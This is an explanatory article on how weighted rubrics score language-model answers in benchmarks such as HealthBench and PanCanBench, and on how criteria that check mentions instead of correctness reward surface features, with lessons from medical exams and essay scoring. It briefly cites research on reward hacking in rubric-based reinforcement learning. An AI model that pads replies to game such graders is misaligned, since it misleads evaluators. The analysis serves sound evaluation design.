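# Rubrics that reward checkable surface features instead of correctness

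## How a rubric turns an open-ended answer into a score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer that has no single correct wording. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Researchers have more recently applied the method to language models, because people now ask these models questions that a doctor, a lawyer or a scientist would need several paragraphs to answer. A typical weakness of rubrics is that a criterion may check only whether the answer mentions a topic or follows a format, so an answer can earn most of the points even if its conclusion is wrong.

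### Why an answer key does not work

A test with an answer key compares each answer with a stored solution. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, a mathematics problem usually has one right number, and a computer program passes or fails its tests. Most well-known tests of language models work this way. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,100 tasks that professionals in law and finance wrote from their own practice. The paper argues that tests with an answer key give a limited view of how a model performs in professional work, where questions call for judgement and knowledge of the context. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about health advice and scientific research in *OPD Before RL*.

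Suppose a clinician writes that a patient's joint bleed will not stop and asks what to do. Two good replies may share almost no sentences, so matching the text against a reference answer would fail. A reply can also be partly right. It may name the correct treatment but leave out the dose and not mention that the patient needs the intensive care team immediately, and a useful score has to reflect all of that.

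One alternative is to show people two answers and ask which they prefer, as several public ranking sites do. Akyürek and colleagues find the resulting scores noisy and hard to interpret, since a preference does not show what was wrong with the losing answer. Another is to ask a judge for a single overall grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces rubrics to educational measurement and classifies them by how finely they divide up quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade, and an analytic rubric yields a separate grade for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric lists single statements that the judge can only mark true or false. The large professional benchmarks of recent years mostly use these yes-or-no criteria, as does the scoring described below.

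### Criteria, weights and verdicts

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and later studies reuse it more often than any other example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message, to which the model under test replies. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation.

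Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, never zero. The points are positive if the criterion describes something the reply should contain or do, and negative if it describes something the reply should avoid. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. They quote one criterion worth +7, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". Warfarin is a blood thinner, and an overdose can cause serious bleeding. About 30 per cent of the criteria in their sample were negative.

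The weights are the rubric authors' estimates of each criterion's importance. In *PRBench*, which uses the same range of points, the expert first picks one of six levels and then a number within it. Weights of +8 to +10 are for content without which the reply would fail to address the question, +1 to +3 for welcome extras, and −8 to −10 for errors that make the reply invalid or harmful. Under the rules of *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, authors must also weigh each criterion by its clinical and informational importance, and word it so that the reply gets full credit or none.

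HealthBench also groups its criteria by the quality they measure. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public re-implementation, 39 per cent of criteria concern completeness, 33 per cent accuracy, 16 per cent context awareness, 8 per cent communication quality and 4 per cent instruction following.

Someone then has to decide whether the reply meets each criterion. Human examiners are too slow and expensive when there are tens of thousands of criteria and dozens of models to compare, so most benchmarks use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the reply and returns the verdicts. In HealthBench the judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Inspect Evals documents a procedure that sends the judge the whole conversation, one criterion, and instructions on the form of the verdict. This is repeated for every criterion, so a single reply may take ten to twenty calls.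 Others save money by submitting the whole rubric at once, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges that a reply must satisfy every part of a criterion, unless the criterion introduces examples with words like "such as", in which case one example is enough. The instructions also clarify that for a negative criterion, "met" means that the fault is present, so a concise reply does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose" and loses no points.

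To test how far these verdicts can be trusted, Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 graded examples from HealthBench. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and reaches 1 when two graders never differ. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. Akyürek and colleagues found similar parity in law and finance, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.802 against the experts and two experts scored 0.813 against each other. The AI judge therefore does about as well as a second human would, which is a modest standard in medicine because physicians disagree a good deal about what a reply has said.

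### The formula, and one reply scored

The rubric score is the sum of the points for all criteria that the reply meets, divided by the largest sum it could have reached. In the notation of *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), let $w_{ij}$ be the points of criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The score for the conversation is then

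$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The numerator runs over all criteria, positive and negative. The denominator runs over the positive ones only, because the best possible reply meets all of those and none of the others. Such a reply scores exactly 1. Nothing comparable holds at the bottom: a reply that commits enough listed faults falls below zero. The score of a model on the whole benchmark is the average over its $N$ conversations, which all count equally however many criteria they have, cut off at 0 and 1:

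$$S = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)\right)$$

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test a medical assistant made by their own company, Synduct. One of its poor replies illustrates all of this. The user is treating a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly. A large joint bleed has continued despite factor replacement, an infusion of the missing clotting protein, and the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The assistant advised giving fluids and continuing factor replacement, but did not tell the user to call for help.

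| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user in the first one or two sentences to call for help | +10 | not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency services | −10 | met | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and provides specific dosing | +8 | not met | 0 |

The reply earns 7 − 10 = −3 points. The positive criteria add up to 10 + 7 + 8 = 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12, which is clipped to 0. If the same reply had opened with an instruction to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. That sentence adds 0.80 to the score before clipping, because it earns 10 points and also avoids the 10-point penalty for omitting it.

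A benchmark's score can depend on when negative scores are clipped to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues clip every reply, whereas Inspect Evals lets single replies go negative and clips only the average. Suppose a benchmark has two conversations, one scored −0.12 and the other 0.80. Clipping only the average gives 0.34. Clipping each reply first gives 0.40, because any harm that would push a reply's score below zero no longer lowers the average.

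A second way of normalising produces quite different scores from the same verdicts, so two rubric scores are comparable only if they were normalised the same way. In their training reward, Mahmoud and colleagues credit a reply for every fault it avoids and divide by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. The haemophilia reply would then score 7/35, or 0.20, instead of −0.12. When they graded one small model's HealthBench replies both ways, its average was 0.212 under the original formula and 0.474 under the alternative. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent method, rescaling between the lowest and highest possible totals, when they compare models on one category of criteria at a time. They do this because a category may contain only negative criteria, which would leave the ordinary formula with no positive points to divide by.

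Inspect Evals lists results from the original HealthBench study, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.16, the later GPT-4o scored 0.32, and o3, a model from 2025, scored 0.60. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13. Their low score may reflect what they left out rather than what they didn't know, because the formula gives no points for unstated knowledge and even a sound short reply leaves out a great deal. Incompleteness also lowered the scores of the Google summaries that Agnoli and colleagues graded, which received 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy, 21.6 per cent for completeness and 38.2 per cent overall. Part of any difference between two scores may therefore come from something other than competence, which testing specialists call construct-irrelevant variance.

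Negative criteria cover only the faults that the rubric's writers anticipated. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, Agnoli and colleagues found it in 22.2 per cent of the summaries. A false claim that nobody anticipated loses no points unless the rubric also has a general criterion against false statements and the judge recognises the error.

### Presence criteria and correctness criteria

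The usefulness of a "met" verdict depends on how the criterion is worded. Suppose a question includes a patient's blood results, with creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, at a normal 0.9 mg/dL. One author writes the criterion "mentions the creatinine value", and another writes "gives creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL". A reply that reports 9.0 mg/dL, which would mean severe kidney failure, meets the first criterion but not the second.

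A reply meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as a topic, a term, a disclaimer or a format. It meets a correctness criterion only if a claim, value, decision or inference that it states is right. In the haemophilia rubric, "Mentions fluid resuscitation" is a presence criterion. The criterion on factor replacement is also a presence criterion if read literally, though it sounds stricter. Any specific dose would meet it, even a dangerous one. A correctness criterion would name the right dose or range for this patient. "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" is already a correctness criterion because it includes the true claim, so a reply that asserts the opposite can't earn the 7 points.

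Criteria that check correctness and criteria that check presence can each add or subtract points. The warfarin criterion subtracts points for a particular wrong decision, so it checks correctness. Akyürek and colleagues give "The response discusses IRC Section 355" as an example of a negative criterion, for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. This criterion checks presence, so applied literally it would also penalize a careful lawyer who mentioned Section 355 to explain why it did not apply.

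Correctness criteria also differ in whether they include the right answer. If the criterion includes it, as with the 0.9 mg/dL, the judge only has to compare the reply with it. A judge applying a more general criterion, such as whether the reply contains any medical error, has to know the medicine.

Mahmoud and colleagues define "presence-based" criteria more broadly, including those that check for a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Under the definitions above, that is a correctness criterion, so their figure for the share of presence criteria in real rubrics is higher than the narrower definition would give.

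Researchers now use rubric scores to train models as well as to compare them. Wang and colleagues used 4,500 of the HealthBench conversations for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each (here, the rubric score), and gradually changes to produce more answers like those that scored high.

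## Points earned by something other than competence

Specialists in educational testing have long had terms for what happens when a criterion checks whether an answer mentions something instead of whether the answer is correct. They also have decades of evidence from examinations of medical students, doctors and essay writers. They call the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure the "construct". For a medical question, the construct might be clinical competence. If a reply with the wrong creatinine value earns as many points as a reply with the right one, the points depend partly on something other than competence.

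### Two ways for a score to miss its construct

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described two threats to the meaning of a score. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure, such as a pharmacy examination with no questions about doses. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where the test is too broad and candidates' scores differ partly because of some other ability or habit, such as a readiness to guess. The American Psychological Association's testing standards also call these construct deficiency and construct contamination. The National Research Council's school testing report *High Stakes* (1999) treats looking for both as the main task in checking a test.

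Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases such as a science test with so much reading that poor readers score below their knowledge of science. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when clues in the format, or familiarity with the material, let people do well without the ability being tested. His examples include a sight-reading examination in which some musicians already know the piece. When examiners credit every topic mentioned, the exam becomes easier for candidates who have learned this and harder for those who write only what matters, for reasons unrelated to competence.

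A single presence criterion can cause both problems. The dosing criterion in the haemophilia rubric doesn't test whether the dose is right, which is underrepresentation, and it gives points to anyone who habitually states doses, which is irrelevant variance.

Messick admits that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics may seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers count it as part of the broader "mathematical power" that their standards describe. Thoroughness in a medical answer is open to the same dispute. Covering many topics is relevant if the rubric is meant to measure whether a worried patient gets everything she needs to know, but most of that coverage is irrelevant if it is meant to measure whether the diagnosis is right. Completeness is the largest group of criteria in HealthBench, so the relevance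 of much of its score depends on which of these its users think they are measuring.

In *Construct-Irrelevant Variance in High-Stakes Testing* (2004), Haladyna and Downing distinguish tests of a body of knowledge and skills from tests of a cognitive ability that develops slowly. They argue that irrelevant variance affects both in different ways, and that test makers need to know its sources before anyone uses the scores for serious decisions.

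### Why examiners can agree and still be wrong

A candidate's score can be written as three parts:

$$X = A + I + E$$

Here $A$ is the ability that the test should measure, $I$ is the irrelevant component, and $E$ is random error, such as an examiner's lapse of attention. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the score:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

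Random error changes when a second examiner marks the same answer. The irrelevant component mostly does not, because a candidate who mentions everything does so for every examiner. Suppose that two examiners mark the same set of answers and their errors are independent and equally large. The correlation between their marks is then

$$r_{12} = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_I^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Reliability, the extent to which scores repeat, therefore reflects both $A$ and $I$. Messick includes this in his definition by describing the contamination as "excess reliable variance". Users of the scores usually want to know the correlation between score and ability, which is $\sigma_A/\sigma_X$.

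The table compares two invented examinations, each with a total variance of 100 for a single examiner's marks. The first uses a long list of presence criteria that any examiner can tick without hesitation. In the second, examiners judge whether the candidate's conclusion is sound, and they disagree more.

| | Presence checklist | Judgement of soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from ability | 50 | 70 |
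| Variance from the irrelevant component | 40 | 5 |
| Variance from random error | 10 | 25 |
| Correlation between two examiners | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of one examiner's mark with ability | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of four examiners' average with ability | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Examiners agree much more when they mark with the checklist, but their marks measure competence less well. A candidate who is 5 points above average in ability but loses 8 points for writing tersely has an expected mark 3 points below average, and adding examiners would not change that. Averaging the marks of four examiners cuts the variance of the random error to a quarter. This helps the examination marked without the checklist a good deal, but it hardly helps the checklist examination at all, because most of the error in the checklist marks is not random.

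On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but this agreement is evidence about $E$. The AI judge and the physicians applied the same criteria, so if those criteria reward irrelevant features, both sets of verdicts would too.

The arithmetic needs two qualifications. First, some irrelevant variance comes from the examiners and can show up as disagreement. *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* lists examiners' severity and their sensitivity to the scenario in a question among the sources of this variance, and proposes a statistical model that estimates them separately. Second, ability and the irrelevant component may be correlated, for instance if better doctors also write more. The variance of the score then contains a further term, $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, I)$, and analyzing the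 scores alone cannot show how much of the total is due to ability. Researchers need outside evidence, which they can get by giving the same people the same task in two formats, comparing groups whose competence is already known, or changing the irrelevant feature on purpose. Examiners of doctors and of essays have tried all three.

### The reward for thoroughness in patient management problems

Norcini (1985) explains that the cost of direct observation and of most kinds of simulation left medical examiners relying on two paper tests, multiple-choice questions, which they took to measure knowledge, and patient management problems, which simulated the handling of a case. In a patient management problem, the candidate read a short opening scene and then chose from printed lists of questions to ask, examinations to perform, tests to order and treatments to give. The result of each choice was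 printed beside it in invisible ink, which the candidate developed. A panel of doctors had weighted the options beforehand, so the scoring key worked much like a rubric in which most criteria are about whether the candidate did something.

Norman and Feightner (1981), in *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, tested whether students behave the same way on paper as with a person. They wrote four clinical problems, each with a paper version and a version for a simulated patient, a person trained to portray the illness. Sixty-five final-year medical students each did one problem in each format in the second week of a family medicine placement and another pair in the seventh week. In every section of the problem, the students selected between 20 and 150 per cent more options on paper than with the simulated patient. The format and the particular case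 accounted for more of the variation than lasting differences between the students did, which is a problem for an examination meant to rank students.

The printed list is the most likely cause. A doctor facing a patient has to think of each question and spend time asking it, while a candidate with a list only has to recognise an option that looks sensible, and usually loses little by choosing it.

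A more damaging result was that people of intermediate expertise outscored experts on patient management problems, as Schuwirth and van der Vleuten (2020) recall in *A history of assessment in medical education*. An expert often recognises a disease from a few well-chosen questions and skips the rest, and may lose points for each skipped question if the scoring key rewards data-gathering.

How much this result matters depends on what makes a test valid, which Schuwirth and van der Vleuten say was disputed in the early 1980s. Lee Cronbach held that a test was valid only if its scores behaved as the theory of the construct predicted, so if experts solve clinical problems better, they must score higher. Robert Ebel replied that educational tests differ from psychological ones, and that test writers build in validity by planning the content carefully and writing items that are each worth asking.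 People who trust a rubric because physicians wrote every criterion take a similar position. That position is reasonable as long as each item is worth doing for the case at hand, but the experts' scores suggest that many items were not.

One remedy was to keep the test and change how it was scored, but this does little if candidates are still choosing from the same lists. *Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* (1988) describes nine scoring systems for 16 problems from a certifying examination, including one that measured efficiency and one derived empirically from experts. Across 4,590 candidates, scores from all nine correlated highly with one another and with the multiple-choice scores. They also correlated moderately with program directors' ratings of the candidates' clinical competence, but none added significantly to what the multiple-choice scores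 already predicted.

Changing what candidates had to produce looked more promising. *A Criterion-Referenced Approach to Measuring Medical Problem Solving* (1985) tested an index that included an open-ended list of possible diagnoses, using 15 problems and 175 students. The new index was better than the traditional proficiency index at separating students who had mastered the material from those who had not. The US National Board of Medical Examiners removed the printed list from a computer simulation it tried out in 1989 and 1990. According to *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, candidates typed their own requests, which the program matched against 3,000 recognised actions, and the scoring gave partial credit for timing and order as well as for choosing appropriate actions.

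In 1992, Canada's medical licensing examination replaced patient management problems with key features problems, which are short cases scored only on the steps that are critical or that candidates often get wrong. The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) call the move away from testing thoroughness one of the hardest things for new authors to accept. In a case of knee pain, for instance, the only diagnosis that earns points may be septic arthritis, a joint infection that inexperienced doctors tend to miss. Giving credit for other plausible diagnoses would make it harder to tell from the scores which candidates had recognized the infection.

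One worked case in the guidelines describes a woman, 31 weeks pregnant, with painless vaginal bleeding. Candidates name one leading diagnosis, then select immediate steps from a list of 16. The key gives one point for each of four features and averages them. The candidate should name placenta praevia (a placenta lying over or near the cervix), order a pelvic ultrasound, not send the patient home, and not perform a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding. Anyone who selects more than six steps gets zero on all three features that the list tests. A candidate who names the right diagnosis and selects all 16 steps therefore scores 0.25, while one who names it and selects only the ultrasound, an intravenous line and a blood count scores 1. If the key instead gave a point for each useful step, the first candidate would score higher than the second.

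The shorter cases also reduce random error. According to the guidelines, performance on one clinical problem typically shares less than 10 to 15 per cent of its variance with performance on another, so a reliable total score requires many cases. Half a day allows 30 to 40 key features cases but only 10 to 12 patient management problems. The key features format has a weakness, though, because a blank paper would earn two of the four points in the bleeding case, which are given for things the candidate did not do.

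### Experts and the checklist

Medical schools also examine students in person through the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of timed stations. At each station, they interview a simulated patient or carry out a procedure while an examiner scores them, traditionally by marking checklist items as done or not done.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared students on clinical placements, family medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and experienced family physicians. An examiner scored each interview with a yes-or-no checklist and with ratings of overall performance. The experienced physicians received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores. The low scores that physicians received on HealthBench are similar, although writing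 a reply to a stranger is a different task from conducting an interview.

In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in videotaped interviews to find out what experienced interviewers do differently. Fourteen people at each of the same three levels conducted two 15-minute interviews each. Questions made up 76 per cent of what the students said and 67 per cent of what the family physicians said. Much of the rest was empathic comments, information for the patient and summaries of what the patient had said, which earn nothing on a checklist that only counts questions. This suggests that the checklists left out part of the skill they were meant to measure, as well as rewarding thoroughness. However, the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only the use of summary statements differed significantly between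 the groups. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count.

Results from surgery are milder. Regehr and colleagues (1998) examined 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth year of training, on eight simulated operations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist specific to the operation and then a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. Global ratings were more consistent across the eight stations, with a coefficient of 0.89 when they followed a checklist and 0.85 when given alone, compared with 0.79 for the checklists. Checklist scores accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71 per cent. Global ratings also predicted independent assessments of the finished operation better than checklists did.

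In the surgical study, checklist scores rose with training, and there was no sign of seniors scoring below juniors. The scores were, however, less informative than an expert's overall judgment. The type of task may explain the contrast with the interviews. Each kind of operation has steps that every surgeon must complete, so recording those steps comes close to measuring surgical skill. An interview has fewer required steps, and a good interviewer drops questions as the diagnosis becomes clear.

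Global ratings are also imperfect evidence of competence, since an examiner may be responding to a confident manner. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a Canadian study, warns that generic rating scales may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. A gap between a checklist score and a global rating does not by itself show which is inaccurate.

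### What checklists do well

Examiners had good reasons for adopting checklists. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten trace the push for structured tests to the 1960s, when many people in medical education considered the existing examinations subjective, unreliable and biased. Unlike an overall grade from a respected clinician, a checklist ensures that every examiner holds candidates to the same published demands and looks at the whole task, including dull parts such as checking for allergies. Examiners can also use it to show failing students exactly which steps they missed.

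Later evidence is also more favorable to checklists. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, cite a review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues (2015), which concluded that the case for checklists was stronger than the early work had implied. They also cite Wood and Pugh (2019), who found checklists as sensitive as rating scales to levels of expertise. Homer and colleagues argue that much of the criticism concerns an outdated kind of checklist, a long series of isolated actions each marked done or not done.

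The final-year examination at Leeds is an example of what has replaced older checklists. A station typically has 13 items, which carry different weights. Some are key features, and others combine related actions that the examiner grades together on three levels. Many of the items assess how well the candidate did something. An older checklist might have had a box for "measures blood pressure". At Leeds, a student gets full credit only for a reading within 5 per cent of the correct value, partial credit for one within 10 per cent, and otherwise nothing.

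Homer and colleagues rescored one year's examination with simple weights to see whether the carefully designed weights mattered. Eight candidates, 3 per cent of the year group, received a different decision about whether they had to sit a second set of stations. The researchers estimate that these eight were about 30 per cent of the candidates near the pass mark. Five of them had met the standard only under the simple scheme. The designed weights also brought checklist scores closer to the examiners' global grades, by a statistically significant amount. Overall reliability was only marginally higher, so a check on reliability alone would have missed most of the benefit.

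The defence therefore covers checklists that use a few telling items to grade the quality of the work, but not long lists. Homer and colleagues themselves note that overly detailed scoring rubrics can add construct-irrelevant variance.

### Essays written to please a machine

The medical candidates were mostly being thorough. Research on automated essay scoring shows what happens when writers set out to earn points by irrelevant means.

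Computers have scored student essays since 1966, when Project Essay Grade appeared. Such programs use features a computer can measure to predict the marks human examiners would give. Average word length, for example, can stand in for quality of vocabulary. Les Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls these features numerical proxies for the qualities of good writing. ETS has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999.

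ETS soon invited writing specialists to trick e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told them how the program worked and asked them to answer essay questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, with essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained human readers also scored the essays for comparison. Results varied by writer, but the specialists found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not evaluate essays accurately if a high-stakes exam used it as the only examiner.

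Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of automated essay scoring, extended the test with the BABEL Generator, a program that produces meaningless essays. It was meant to show that a student could get a high score from several scoring programs with any text, however incoherent, by including the features those programs treat as proxies for good writing.

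ETS has responded in several ways. In a later chapter, also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag the kind of essay that had fooled the program. Perelman describes another safeguard, reported by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor of ETS in 2018, that identifies essays generated by BABEL. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) had already presented a version with a small set of features chosen to be meaningful and a scoring model that experts could inspect and set by their own judgement. ETS notes in a research bulletin that human scoring also has faults. Examiners' standards drift over time, and little research explains how they think as they mark, which is why important examinations usually have two people read each essay.

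These are fair points, and the last applies to any comparison with human readers. But the flags catch only the crudest cases. If a student adds long words and stock transitions to a coherent but empty essay, the flags miss it because it doesn't look like generated nonsense, and the additions still raise its score on the proxies. Replacing weak proxies with meaningful features helps more, because a writer who improves those features may also write better.

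Developers originally defended the programs by showing how closely their scores matched human marks. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, replies that this agreement proved insufficient evidence of validity. The specialists' essays suggest one reason. A proxy such as vocabulary can track quality well when students are simply trying to write a good essay, since those with large vocabularies often do write better. The relationship weakens once writers know about the proxy and aim for it, and a high correlation measured on earlier essays can't reveal this in advance. Herrington and Moran, who submitted their own work to two scoring programs, were also concerned that machine scoring may teach students that surface features of language matter more than content, according to an annotated bibliography from the NCTE, the American association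 of English teachers.

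## Why criteria come to ask whether something is mentioned

Essay-scoring programs rely on surface features because those are what a computer can measure. The physicians and lawyers who write rubrics can put any requirement into words, including that the conclusion be right, yet many of their criteria check only whether something is mentioned. This happens mostly because of how people produce rubrics, and nearly every cause began as a sensible answer to a practical problem.

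### The rules for a well-formed criterion

Guides to writing criteria largely agree. Akyürek and colleagues told their finance and law experts to make each criterion atomic (it evaluates exactly one thing), objective (most readers would agree on whether a reply meets it) and self-contained (the grader needs no information from elsewhere). *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics automatically, uses almost the same rules. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a language model rates every proposed criterion partly on whether a grader could answer it yes or no from the reply alone.

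The rule that criteria must be self-contained favours correctness. A guide printed in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) rejects the criterion "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accepts one that names Ottawa. When a rubric writer knows the answer and can state it in a few words, following this rule makes the criterion check that the answer is correct, not just that one is given.

The demand for objectivity works less well. The same guide rejects "the response must be accurate" as too vague, which is reasonable because two graders would check different claims with different amounts of care. But only a general criterion like this covers errors nobody foresaw, and most authors who delete it don't replace it.

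Atomicity causes a different loss, because splitting a criterion can remove the link between a conclusion and its reasons. The guide's example splits a criterion about George Washington into one for being the first US president and one for serving two terms. Nothing is lost there because the facts are independent, but professional conclusions usually depend on their reasons. If an author splits "recommends surgery because the tumour has not reached the artery", one criterion covers the recommendation and another covers the tumour, but neither checks that the tumour's position supports the recommendation. *From Structure to Validity* lets a combined criterion stay in the rubric as a heading, but counts only its single-requirement parts as final scoring criteria. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, is an exception because its rules require authors to demand an explanation of why something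 is so.

The judge's instructions can add to the effect. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, has a default prompt that defines "met" as meaning that what the criterion describes is present in the reply. This is harmless when the criterion contains the right answer, but it encourages judges to take criteria like the one on dosing in the haemophilia rubric literally.

### One criterion, rewritten three times

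An invented case shows how the rules can combine. A man with type 2 diabetes reports an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 25 and asks whether to keep taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. Doctors should not give metformin to patients with an eGFR below 30, because it can build up and cause a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Suppose one model replies, "An eGFR of 25 means your kidneys can handle metformin, so carry on as before." The table shows successive edits to a 10-point criterion.

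| Reason for the edit | Criterion after the edit | Points for the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | Tells the patient to stop metformin because an eGFR of 25 is below the safe limit of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Atomic | (a) Tells the patient to stop metformin; (b) states that metformin is unsafe below an eGFR of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Graders disagreed on (a) when a reply said that a doctor "may want to review" the drug | (a) Addresses whether the patient should continue metformin | 5 of 10 |
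| A reviewer noted that some sources give the limit in another measure | (b) Mentions kidney function as a factor in metformin use | 10 of 10 |

The first edit does no harm on this reply, but it removes the link between the finding and the advice. The next two edits settle real disputes by requiring less of the reply, though no rule made this necessary. After the graders' dispute, the author could have added that advising a review does not count as telling the patient to stop. For the limit, she could have listed both measures. Either repair takes clinical knowledge and a decision about borderline replies, neither of which is needed to write "addresses" or "mentions".

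### Filtering for agreement

Much of this editing happens because graders disagree. For *PanCanBench*, two cancer specialists in training independently wrote rubrics for each question. Two AI judges then scored the same replies with each rubric. Where their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a third AI model rewrote the rubric, on the theory that two judges will agree if the criteria are clear.

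One of the rewritten criteria concerned high-dose vitamin C. The original was only a claim that the treatment "has not been proven to improve outcomes" in any cancer. One judge gave a reply all 10 points because it did not support using vitamin C, while the other gave it nothing because it did not mention that the evidence was inconclusive. Under the rewritten criterion, the response "should explicitly state" the original sentence. This is still a correctness criterion because it contains the true claim, but it now tests whether the reply includes that sentence instead of what position the reply takes. A reply that sensibly steers the patient away from vitamin C without including the sentence earns nothing.

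*PanCanBench* also required that a pre-medical undergraduate could apply every criterion without expert judgement. In its sample rubric for a question about vitamin C trials, 15 of the 44 points are for two true claims written into the criteria, that US regulators have not approved the treatment and that the main cancer guidelines do not recommend it. Much of the rest is for mentioning the phase of at least one trial, whether it was randomised, the number of patients in each arm, a mechanism, and possible toxicities. If these criteria are read literally, a reply could give the wrong phase and the wrong number of patients and still keep the points. No criterion covers whether the trials found any benefit.

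Discarding criteria has a similar effect to rewriting them. A project that keeps only the criteria graders agree on tends to lose those about whether an argument holds together or whether a reply weighs the risks sensibly, because experts differ on these. The remaining rubric is more reliable, but a reliable score can still depend heavily on something irrelevant, as in the invented examinations of the previous section.

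### Reference answers and the price of checking facts

Many rubric writers work from a model answer or sample replies, and the quickest way to turn a good answer into a rubric is to put "states that" in front of each sentence. RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, generates rubrics from reference responses in bulk, and *Rubricon* can take an expert's answer as input. Criteria copied from an answer are often accurate, but they also include its incidental details. An example the expert happened to choose becomes a requirement, and an equally sound reply that uses another example loses points. A good reference answer also contains no mistakes, so copying from it produces no criteria about mistakes.

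Checking facts also takes a lot of work. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rule that a grader must be able to verify each criterion without searching outside it. Its example is a criterion that requires the reply to name any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, which becomes acceptable once the criterion's author lists all three names. This works for closed lists but can't cover everything else a reply may assert.

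*PanCanBench* measured factual errors separately. One model broke each reply into single claims. Two other models with web search then judged every claim, and a claim counted as an error only if both rejected it. One GPT-5 reply about clinical trials contained more than 20 claims, while the rubrics average 11 criteria per question. In a check against 100 replies that the researchers reviewed by hand, the procedure had a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent and missed 3.2 per cent of errors, so the problem is mainly the amount of work involved.

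This extra work was still needed even with the rubric scores. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of 22 models, at 82.3 per cent, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models in the comparison. A small Llama model described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, the kind of error that the rubrics were not written to catch.

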